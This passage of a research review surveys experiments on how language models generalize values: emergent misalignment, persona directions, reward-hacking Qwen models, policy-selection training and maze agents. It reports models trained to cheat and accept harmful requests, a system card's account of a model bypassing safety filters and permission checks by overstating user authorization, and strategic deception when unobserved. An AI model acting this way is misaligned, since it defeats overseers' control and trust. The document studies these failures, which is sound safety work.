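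An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supported a causal link. They trained a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" instruction as it did by default, then taught it to cheat under that instruction. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, so the cheating spread almost completely. They infer that the default persona influences all the others, so training that alters it affects every role.

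On this account, refusal training under the default persona should carry over to other roles, and it partly does. The original Qwen3-4B accepted none of the harmful requests by default and 76.1% of them when instructed to be malicious. After it was trained to accept harmful requests by default, it still accepted 26.2% when instructed to refuse them. In both cases, the default behaviour partly persisted despite an instruction to do the opposite.

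### Persona features inside the model

If training can change a model's character, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in its activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. They proceeded in three steps:

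1. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
3. They subtracted the features from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment fell.

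Ten features passed both tests. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In a separate experiment, reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes named a persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did.

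Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran more demanding causal tests on Qwen2.5-32B. They found a persona direction using misaligned and aligned answers and the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction. They then inserted it into another model that shared only pretraining with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when a random direction of the same size was inserted. Removing the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%.

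The random controls matter because any large disturbance can damage a model's behaviour. The transplant effect is still small. The 2.83% comes from three training runs because a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. The researchers also used the same eight questions to find the direction and to test it. On 20 new questions, an untrained base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the persona direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with neither.

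As in Li and colleagues' tests of Olmo-3.1-32B, the persona direction depended on the training data. After correction for features common to all activations, the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of only 0.27, and other pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Removing the insecure-code direction did not fix the model trained on medical advice. Steering that kind of model away from its persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. So a persona direction can contribute to misbehaviour without being its only cause.

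The training method also affects whether a model takes on the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen on insecure code by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, it gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. The rate was 0.3% when they adjusted all its parameters on the same data. With training on bad medical advice, both methods produced rates above 20%.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how such traits spread between topics. If *p* is the rate of a trait on the training topic and *q* its rate on another, then across five models

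Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of home-repair questions. At 84% on the first topic, it would reach about 54% on the second.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter, with a slope of 0.37 from medical to home-repair advice, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. The choice of layers made little difference to the spread of flattery. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were also much better for flattery than for unsafe advice. The consistent line suggests that a trait behaves like a single disposition across topics, but it does not show whether that disposition belongs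 to the model or to a character.

### Do trained characters survive role-play?

Character training is the part of post-training that gives an assistant its personality and apparent values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version and used it to give three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, then used DPO to train the model towards answers that a larger model had written in character. Finally, they trained the model on 12,000 texts it had written itself, in which it described its character or talked to a copy of itself.

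To test whether the result was deeper than role-play, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts and added eight instructions to drop any act and respond naturally. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from each response. On average, it was correct more often for the character-trained models than for models whose persona came from a prompt or from an adjustment to their activations.

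In a second test, the trained model had to continue from an answer written by the original, untrained model. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In-character answers and self-description | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These traits clearly persist, but a classifier can recognize sarcasm or poetry from style alone. The models also had to drop a role rather than take on a different one. To learn whether a value survives role-play, a researcher would have to train a model to be honest, ask it to play a liar, and check whether it deceives the real user.

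When a model does badly in Igbo, a comprehension test can help to show whether it understood the request. The same test may be harder to interpret when the model has been trained to adopt a persona, because it may understand a question but answer wrongly because the persona calls for it. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after training on the malicious persona, possibly because the persona's written description called for misleading answers.

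In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate performance from belief. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and collected false statements that each persona would have believed, such as the claim that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations scored each statement from 0 (like a typical falsehood) to 1 (like a typical truth). They also had the model assert each statement, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether the model used the statement in later reasoning.

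| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models adopted their identities 98% of the time, so a failure to adopt the persona does not explain why they retracted so readily. They often retracted while staying in character. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one uses different statements and its probe score covers only those that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Even so, two models can adopt a persona equally convincingly and still differ greatly in how firmly they stand by their claims.

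### A new goal or a new character?

A model that misbehaves broadly after narrow training can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to different predictions. Its own goal may have changed, so that any character it plays now serves that goal. Or it may have switched to a different default character, and the goals belong to that character.

| Test | If the model's own goal changed | If its character changed |
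|---|---|---|
| Assign a different character | The model still pursues the goal when it can | The goal disappears with the old character |
| Ask about unrelated subjects | Answers stay normal | Other traits of the character appear |
| Have the model write text outside the assistant's part | The goal still affects the text | The goal has little effect |

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, favour an account close to the second reading. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one, the assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. The underlying model might have goals of its own, or it might be a neutral simulator. Between these extremes, it might learn to pick whichever character keeps users engaged, and so pursue an aim that none of the characters has.

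Weird generalization supports the character reading, since a goal of using old bird names gives no reason to miscount the states. Betley and colleagues found stronger evidence in another experiment, where they trained GPT-4.1 on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals from that film, although the training data never mentioned the year. If the model had made the benevolent goals its own, it should have kept them.

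Other evidence is harder to fit to either reading. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a harmful programming task. Claude wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about even odds. Claude's preferences therefore affected text outside the assistant's part, as the goal reading predicts, although the model may have been writing the user's words in the assistant's character. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, as a pretrained model would, and showed no sign of a goal.

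Persistence across roles is also inconclusive, because it could come from a changed goal or from a changed default persona that influences every other role. For example, after Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards that it could obtain by cheating, it cheated on 53.6% of coding tasks even when instructed not to. Sturgeon and colleagues' results are some evidence against the simplest version of the character reading, in which emergent misalignment is just another role. They suggest that emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world, while role-play selects a character that the model already contains.

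The character reading can also explain almost any odd behaviour as a poor performance. Marks and colleagues discuss Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of denying correct sums and then affirming them, which no ordinary character would do. They suggest that the model is trying to portray an assistant about which it has learned contradictory things. That may be right, but the character reading needs to be tested against predictions made in advance.

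The answer matters for safety because values that belong to a character last only while the model plays that character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the main dimension along which a model's characters differ runs roughly from the default assistant to all the others. According to Marks and colleagues, emotional conversations can move a model away from the assistant's end and make it behave less like an assistant. Nobody has told the model to play a role in such a conversation, so obedience cannot explain its behaviour. This kind of drift is therefore a cleaner test of the model's values than asking it to play a villain.

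## What happens when two rules fit the training data equally well?

Developers did not design most models' training as a test of values, so researchers usually have to work out afterwards which rules fit the data. They can learn more by choosing two rules in advance and building training data that fits both, as in a cue-conflict test. Friedl and colleagues proved only that ambiguous data may produce the wrong rule. Experiments with language models and maze agents have begun to show when this happens.

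### Training that never contradicts an instruction

Suppose a prompt tells a model to respond according to its metadata, includes the tag "lang: English" and asks how to bake a cake. The model answers in English. Researchers fine-tune it on many prompts with this tag, all paired with English answers, then change the tag to Spanish. "Answer in the language of the tag" and "always answer in English" both fit the training data perfectly, but only the first rule would now produce an answer in Spanish.

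A research note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, calls this design behaviour-compatible training. Here, the model's initial behaviour is to obey the tag. The experimenter specifies an alternate behaviour, always using English, that would produce the same outputs on the training prompts but different outputs on the test prompts. Transfer occurs if training replaces the initial behaviour with the alternate one on the test prompts.

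The researchers wanted to know whether a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere would keep its bad behaviour. Training never penalizes that behaviour because it never appears during training. Transfer of the trained behaviour to other settings would improve such a model, but it is a failure for a developer whose model already obeys language tags. That failure fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization if the model can still write Spanish.

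The team ran dozens of variations, mostly starting from an unmodified 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. A result counted as transfer only if the alternate behaviour displaced the initial one on the test prompts and the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The second condition excludes models that ignore an instruction because training has damaged their general abilities.

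### What the language tags showed

The table gives the results for four versions of the language-tag experiment.

| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | The model ignores the tag and answers in English |
| Spanish | English | The model obeys the tag |
| English, French or German, chosen at random | Spanish | The model obeys the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English, chosen at random | Spanish | The model ignores the tag and answers in some form of English |

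The English-only result is surprising because the Qwen model had almost nothing to learn from the training. It already answered more than 95% of the training prompts in the right language. The training answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which also followed the Spanish tag when a prompt included one. Training therefore produced a behaviour that neither model had shown before.

When the researchers swapped English and Spanish, the model still followed the tag. They suggest that Qwen has seen far more English than Spanish, which would make "always answer in English" easier to learn than "always answer in Spanish". But they find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result.

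Under other conditions, a model can keep answering in Spanish when its instructions call for English. In one experiment in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, the instructions were in Spanish and told the model to answer in Spanish if a flag was 0 and in English otherwise. After training in which the flag was always 0, the model answered in Spanish even when the flag was 1. This prompt differs from the swapped one in both its language and its use of a flag, so either could explain the different result. In a separate experiment that asked for Spanish in capital letters, answering in Spanish generalized only when the system prompt was also in Spanish. The language of the instructions therefore seems to matter, as well as the language of the answers.

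Training on English, French and German tags rules out "always answer in English", but it does not logically force the model to obey a Spanish tag, because the rule "obey the tag if it names English, French or German, and otherwise use one of those three" fits the data just as well. The model still generalized as its developers would want. The version with three kinds of English shows that the number of different tags is not what matters. Ordinary English more or less satisfied all three tags, so the model could still ignore them.

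*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found a similar benefit from diversity in a cue-conflict test. Its models had to learn abstract rules about symbols' roles. In the most biased training sets, each symbol always appeared in the same role, so a model could succeed by memorizing each symbol's role. The test reversed these roles. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, models trained on the most biased sets failed the test, but models trained on data without this bias did well. Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias. A large vocabulary presumably favors learning the rule over memorizing individual symbols.

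These results suggest that safety training with examples in several quite different languages would make a model less likely to tie refusal to one of them. This is an extrapolation, because the Qwen model could already follow language tags and diverse training only preserved that ability. Teaching a model a new value may work differently.

### Small changes in wording

The outcome was most predictable when the prompt contained an explicit flag, such as the year. One prompt told the model to write like a 7-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise. After training in which the year was always 2025, the model also wrote like a child when the year was 2026. With prompts of this kind, the trained behaviour almost always carried over to the test. It did so much less often when the prompts had no flag and asked for one behaviour in training and the other in the test.

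They suspect this happens because the prompts are so similar. With a flag, the training and test prompts may differ by a single character. An experiment that distinguishes training from deployment with one label could therefore exaggerate how easily training changes behaviour in deployment.

Other details affected transfer in ways that were hard to predict. A model trained to mention elephants on request still mentioned cats when the test asked for cats, but a model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when the test asked for animals. Results also depended on which model wrote the training answers. Adding unrelated examples of instruction-following, even as 90% of the data, did not prevent transfer. Larger Qwen models were more prone to transfer than smaller ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

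The learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, had a more than proportional effect on transfer. If a high rate produces transfer in *S* steps, a rate *N* times lower might be expected to need about *NS* steps. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* reports cases, with *N* between 6 and 30, in which 6*NS* steps were not enough, and some in which even 50*NS* were not. A researcher who tried only a standard learning rate could wrongly conclude that a behaviour resists training.

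The team also tested inoculation prompting on a smaller Qwen model that they trained on examples of cheating at tasks. Asking for the cheating during training greatly reduced it in the test, but putting gibberish in the same place did not, so the prompt's meaning mattered, not just its presence. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as a flag, with 0 for cheating and 1 for doing what the user wanted, the benefit disappeared. It returned when they reworded the test prompt.

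So a feature that never varies in training can have opposite effects. The Qwen model learned to ignore constant flags, but *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes models that learn to show a behaviour only when a feature that was constant in training is present, as in conditional misalignment.

### Had the model just become worse at following instructions?

A reader of the Qwen results raised the serious objection that the model might ignore a Spanish tag because fine-tuning had made it worse at following instructions in general. If so, the experiments would be weak evidence of which rule the model had learned. Fine-tuning a finished model on a fixed set of answers often does this kind of damage, and the AI company Thinking Machines saw it even when it trained a Qwen model on the model's own answers. MMLU would not detect the problem, because it requires only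 a short answer to each question.

The researchers replied that they would not expect this at their lower learning rates, where transfer was still common. They also tightened their definition to require that a model keep at least 90% of its original performance on a set of difficult reasoning problems and a test of instruction-following, as well as on MMLU. Most of their conclusions held. The main change was that training a model on its own answers looked more effective than before, because it did less damage than training on another model's answers.

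The stricter definition resolves most of the objection, but it still permits a 10% loss, and a general test of instruction-following could miss a weakness confined to language tags. However, such a narrow weakness is close to what the experiment was designed to detect, because a model that follows almost every instruction except the one that never varied in training has learned something specific about that instruction.

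When abilities declined in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, about 40 examples were often enough to recover most of the lost performance on a test. High learning rates therefore seem to suppress abilities more than erase them.

### Why would a model abandon a rule that works?

One candidate explanation is regularization, the tendency of training to favour small weights. The researchers illustrate it with linear regression, and an invented example shows the idea. Let *f* be 1 for an English tag and −1 for a Spanish one, and let a model choose its language from

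*y* = *a* + *bf*,

where *y* = 1 means English and *y* = −1 means Spanish. A model that obeys the tag has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If training includes only English tags, any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data perfectly. A penalty on the size of *b* then pushes the model towards *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives English whatever the tag. If training includes both tags, only *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fit, so the model has to keep reading the tag.

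This accounts for flags, but not why a model would lose its ability to read a flag faster than other abilities that training leaves unused. The researchers also considered a looser idea, that a model adopts whichever rule saves work. Always using English is simpler than checking a tag, but once the tag varies, the model has to check it anyway and may as well follow it. They admit that "saving work" is hard to define well enough to make predictions.

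A third possible explanation is that ignoring the instruction makes the training answers slightly easier to predict, perhaps because a model that attends to a formatting instruction occasionally misapplies it. This cannot fully explain the transfer, which also occurred when the model trained on its own answers, which it already predicted as well as it could.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, reach a related conclusion mathematically. They compare a model that can read all its previous reasoning with one that solves each subtask without seeing the rest. The unrestricted model can represent the correct rule, but it can also fit the training data with a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subtask. A bias towards simplicity makes it learn the shortcut, which fails when that text changes. Hiding the irrelevant text prevents this.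 If a developer knows which cue is irrelevant, removing it may be more reliable than hoping that a capable model will ignore it.

### Training as a choice between policies

The tag experiments started with a model's existing behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues instead planted the alternatives themselves, which allowed them to predict the outcome mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, each of which is a complete way of responding to every kind of prompt. If πᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that policy *i* gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, the model's own probability is

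π(*y* | *x*) = *w*₁π₁(*y* | *x*) + *w*₂π₂(*y* | *x*) + … + *w*ₙπₙ(*y* | *x*),

where the weights *w*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The theory assumes that reinforcement learning changes only the weights and leaves the policies alone.

Let *r*ᵢ be the average reward that policy *i* earns on the training prompts, and let *R* be the average for the whole mixture. Each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Under idealized training, the score changes at the rate

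dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

Policies that earn more than the average reward gain weight, and those that earn less lose it. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum eventually shrinks to zero, a result they call concentration. A policy's behaviour on prompts outside training doesn't affect its weight, so a policy that earns the maximum could behave in any way on those prompts.

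The experiment with prompts labelled "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B" used two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 375 questions in all four combinations of policy and label. Each response began with the name of its policy, so they could see which policy the model was using. After this stage, the model used each policy about half the time.

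When they then rewarded correct answers under label A, without rewarding either name, the model became Alice almost every time, which explains why it stopped answering under label B. Its final accuracy under label A was 63%, close to the unmodified Gemma's 65%, so the training had mostly brought back an ability the model already had. Rewarding answers under label B produced the opposite result.

The effect did not depend on the model's size or on artificial labels. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the rewarded label and fell from 44% to zero under the other. In another version of the experiment, Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, while Bob did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to the reading questions reduced accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

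### Policies that differ in their reasoning language

Barzdukas and colleagues also replaced the names with languages. They created two policies with a newer Gemma model that reasons before it answers. One policy reasoned in English, answered under label A and refused under label B. The other reasoned in Chinese and responded to the labels the opposite way. To get the Chinese examples, they had the model translate its own English reasoning. For the refusal examples, they kept the reasoning and changed only the final answer.

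They then rewarded correct answers under label B. The reward ignored the language of the reasoning.

| Stage | Correct under A | Chinese reasoning under A | Correct under B | Chinese reasoning under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| After rewards under label B only | 11% | 95% | 87% | 97% |

The model switched to Chinese under both labels, and its accuracy under label A collapsed because it refused when responding in Chinese under that label. A developer who looked only at label B would have seen a large improvement and an apparently harmless change of language.

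Here language shows which policy is active, whereas in a test with translated prompts it is part of the input. The result suggests that a change in the language a model reasons in could be a sign that its other behaviour has changed too, at least if earlier training linked the two.

### When two policies earn the same reward

Concentration applies when one policy earns more than another. Barzdukas and colleagues prove a second result, amplification, for two policies that both earn the maximum. The policy that starts with the larger weight increases its lead for as long as the mixture contains worse policies.

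The proof is short. Define *v*ᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), so that a smaller *v*ᵢ means a larger weight. If policies *i* and *j* earn equal rewards, *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ fall at the same rate, and the gap *c* = *v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ stays constant. The ratio of their weights is

*w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ/*v*ᵢ = 1 + *c*/*v*ᵢ,

which grows as *v*ᵢ falls. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and 0.3, and a worse policy has the remaining 0.2. Then *v*ᵢ is 2, *v*ⱼ is about 3.33 and the ratio is 1.67. By the time *v*ᵢ has fallen to 1, the ratio is 2.33. The proof does not establish whether the weaker policy eventually disappears. The result also depends on the training algorithm, because under a variant called natural gradient ascent the ratio stays the same.

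If amplification holds in real models, then when two rules earn the same reward, the model's earlier tendencies determine which one it mainly follows, and training strengthens those tendencies without any evidence in their favour.

One of the paper's experiments comes close to testing this. Each prompt included a year, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused those from later years. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 80% the 2024 policy, 15% the 2025 policy and 5% the 2026 policy. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 policies could give. Afterwards, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time, at least 4.3 times as often as the 2026 policy, compared with 3 times as often in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers then rewarded answers to questions labelled 2026, use of the 2026 policy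 rose to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 remained at zero throughout.

That last figure is limited by the fact that none of the planted policies answered questions from 2027, and neither Alice nor Bob answered under both labels. The intended rule, "answer every question", would have earned just as much reward in training, but the first stage had taught the model not to use it. The experiments therefore show how training selects among flawed policies, but not that it selects a flawed policy over a good one when both are available.

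Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to closely resemble this artificial setup, and they had difficulty removing the labels, the named policies and the simple questions all at once. They suggest using the models to test methods of predicting how training will generalize.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Maze agents are much simpler than language models, and researchers can train hundreds of these agents from scratch. Brown and Young used them to try to predict, from the training history alone, how a goal would generalize. Every goal in their mazes had a colour and a shape. An agent that learns to reach a red cross could be seeking red things, crosses or both, and all three goals fit its training equally well.

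Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, for 108 agents in total. They tested each agent 100 times in each of 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape.

Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were largely coherent. Brown and Young's single score per object, *V*, gives the probability of choosing object *A* over object *B* as

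P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*(*B*) − *V*(*A*))).

These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties.

Which feature an agent pursued depended on how salient each feature was. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross shape influenced agents the most. The color black influenced them the least, probably because the maze walls were also black.

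An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, early training also interfered with later learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This resembles what psychologists call "blocking", in which an animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

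### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. An agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method describes its preferences with just ten hidden numbers, *w*, one for each feature of the objects. If φ lists an object's features, the agent's value for that object is

*V*(φ) = φ · *Sw*.

The matrix *S* records how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. The method then simulates training in stages. Each stage adjusts *w* in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach the current goal, and ends when the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. The next stage starts from the resulting *w*.

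The calculation is simple if training on one feature has no effect on the others. Let *k* be the strength of a feature and *K* the total strength of the goal's two features. If the goal's value at the start of a stage is *V*, each of its features gains

(1/τ − *V*) × *k*/*K*.

The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross, and the target is about 1.43. The table shows the values that result if every feature starts at zero.

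| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

This simplified version reproduces the main findings. The agent trained on a red diamond first keeps valuing diamonds. Because it already values red, its value for a red cross starts closer to the target, so the cross shape gains 0.42 instead of 0.95. Training on the same two goals in the reverse order produces different final preferences.

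Brown and Young estimated *S*, τ and the starting value (57 numbers in all) from 298 agents, after adding some whose mazes also contained a distracting object. The method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for 87.7% of pairs when the comparison took account of trials in which the agent reached neither, and for 79.0% when it did not. These figures are for agents used in the fitting, but the method's average error was almost the same for agents left out of it. When fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the method also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two, with about half the error of random guessing.

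The agent's full history was more informative than its most recent goal. A version of the method that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% of pairs right, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A version that used both goals but ignored their order got 87.1%. Order had clear effects in particular cases, but either it made little difference overall or the method did not capture it well.

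All these agents had the same architecture and training algorithm, and each training history had only one random starting point. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes, but a language model's values may not be additive. For instance, whether helping with a chemistry question is good depends on the question and its purpose together.

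### How predictable is generalization?

What a model will learn from ambiguous data seems easier to predict in some of these experiments than in others. In the mazes, a few dozen fitted numbers were enough to predict most choices. In the mixture experiments, the outcome could be worked out from the policies, their starting weights and the rewards. The language-tag study found some general trends, such as the effect of diverse training data, but no reliable way to predict individual cases. It tentatively concludes that no short theory would explain all its results, because small changes to a prompt could reverse them.

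Much of the difference comes from what the experimenters knew in advance. Brown and Young chose every feature in their mazes and could measure its influence across hundreds of agents. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the policies themselves. Nobody has a comparable list of the features or policies that matter in a finished language model, and few people would have thought to include the difference between "elephants and cats" and "plants and animals". A theory like Brown and Young's might still work for language models, but it would need a very large table of feature strengths, which fits the doubt that a *short* theory exists.

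Generalization that is hard to predict can still be repeatable. When the tag researchers repeated some of their training runs ten times with the data in different random orders, the number of steps it took to remove the initial behaviour varied by up to about a factor of four. They considered that stable enough to expect the same data to produce transfer again within a similar range. A researcher can therefore measure how a particular model generalizes from a particular dataset, even without a theory that predicts it.

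Extending such a measurement to another model is riskier. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, with the direction changing repeatedly over the course of pretraining. If the same data can have opposite effects on two versions of one model, a result about language tags or refusal in this year's model may not hold for its successor.

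## What can these shifts not stand in for?

Developers want to know how a model's values would hold up if it had real power or nobody was watching it. A translated burglary request bears on this only by analogy. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for such analogies explicit. People can't reliably judge a model's work on tasks that are too hard for them, so the paper proposes predicting its behaviour on those tasks from how it responds to loosely similar changes, where people can judge the results. The paper compares this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

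Applied to surface form, the argument has three steps:

1. Researchers observe whether a value survives a change of language, script or format.
2. Whatever makes values fail under such changes also operates when a model gains power or loses supervision.
3. Behaviour under the harmless change is therefore evidence about behaviour under the dangerous one.

The second step is the weak one, because nobody has a theory for values comparable to the one behind wind tunnel tests. A wind tunnel is informative because air obeys the same physics there as in the sky, and engineers know how to scale up the results.

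### Does the premise hold for the shifts that matter?

The answer is different for each kind of dangerous shift.

| Shift of concern | What it may share with a change of surface form | What a change of surface form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Greater power | The model may have learned a value only for familiar situations | Actions that were previously impossible |
| Higher stakes | A habit may weaken when a situation looks unfamiliar | A strong reason to act against the value |
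| Long autonomous tasks | Each decision may come in an unfamiliar form | Errors that build up, and subgoals that the model sets itself |
| Passing time | New words and topics appear | Events and institutions that no training text describes |
| Absence of oversight | A cue can switch a behaviour on or off | A reason to behave differently when nobody is looking |

The analogy is closest for the passage of time, which is partly a change in language, and for behaviour that depends on a simple cue, as in the artificial experiments with years and labels. It is weaker for long tasks, because nearly all tests of surface form score a single reply. A model that makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would look almost perfect in such a test but would complete a task with 1,000 decisions without an error only 37% of the time.

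*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to state such limits. It divides an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts that can change: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how it turns its policy into actions, what those actions do, and what earns a reward. It also distinguishes changes between training and use from changes during use.

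In this taxonomy, translating a prompt changes what the model observes, whereas giving the model more power mainly changes what its actions do. When Wibowo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms in a simple grid world, none did best under every kind of change. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison tested a change in observation, so the taxonomy gives no evidence on whether robustness to new wording carries over to anything else. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers claim robustness only for the parts and conditions they tested. By that standard, a researcher could report that a model refuses burglary requests in 20 languages, but not that its values are robust.

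### The model already knows the language

Pretraining covers most major languages and many encodings, so a test language may be missing only from the part of training that teaches values. Clymer and colleagues point out that fine-tuning accounts for a tiny share of a language model's training and seems to draw out concepts the model already has more than it teaches new ones. If a model already represents burglary similarly in English and Portuguese, a refusal learned in English can easily transfer to Portuguese.

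Pretraining includes translations and mixed-language text, which can align concepts across languages. It may contain nothing that similarly connects answering questions to running a power grid. It includes many stories about people and machines with power, but no record of how this particular model should act when it has some. Good transfer between languages may therefore make transfer in general look easier than it is.

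However, models can generalize to material unlike most of their pretraining. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to judge answers to ordinary Python problems. It then judged answers to problems in an altered version of Python with 96% of the accuracy it could reach after training on such problems directly. Artificial dialects similarly narrow the gap, although their vocabulary and grammar still come from a familiar language.

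### No opportunity, no motive

A burglary request in Zulu gives a model neither an incentive to misbehave nor a new means of doing so, whereas real tasks can provide both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. A test using translated questions would have missed it, because answering a question gives the model no barrier to work around.

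The absence of a motive matters even more if a model is strategically deceptive, meaning that it behaves well under observation in order to pursue another goal later. Let *o* be 1 if the model believes that someone is watching and 0 if it does not, and add this to the invariance condition. A test across two surface forms *r* and *r*′ can then establish at most that

*b*(*c*, *r*, 1) = *b*(*c*, *r*′, 1).

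A deceptive model could satisfy this for every language and cipher and still behave differently when *o* is 0. Adding more languages would not help, because the intended and hidden goals would produce the same behaviour in every test.

Today's failures across languages do not look like models faking safety. A model that was faking it would refuse harmful requests in Yoruba as well as in English, provided it understood them. These tests are therefore better at detecting poor generalization than deception.

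### When an odd prompt looks like a test

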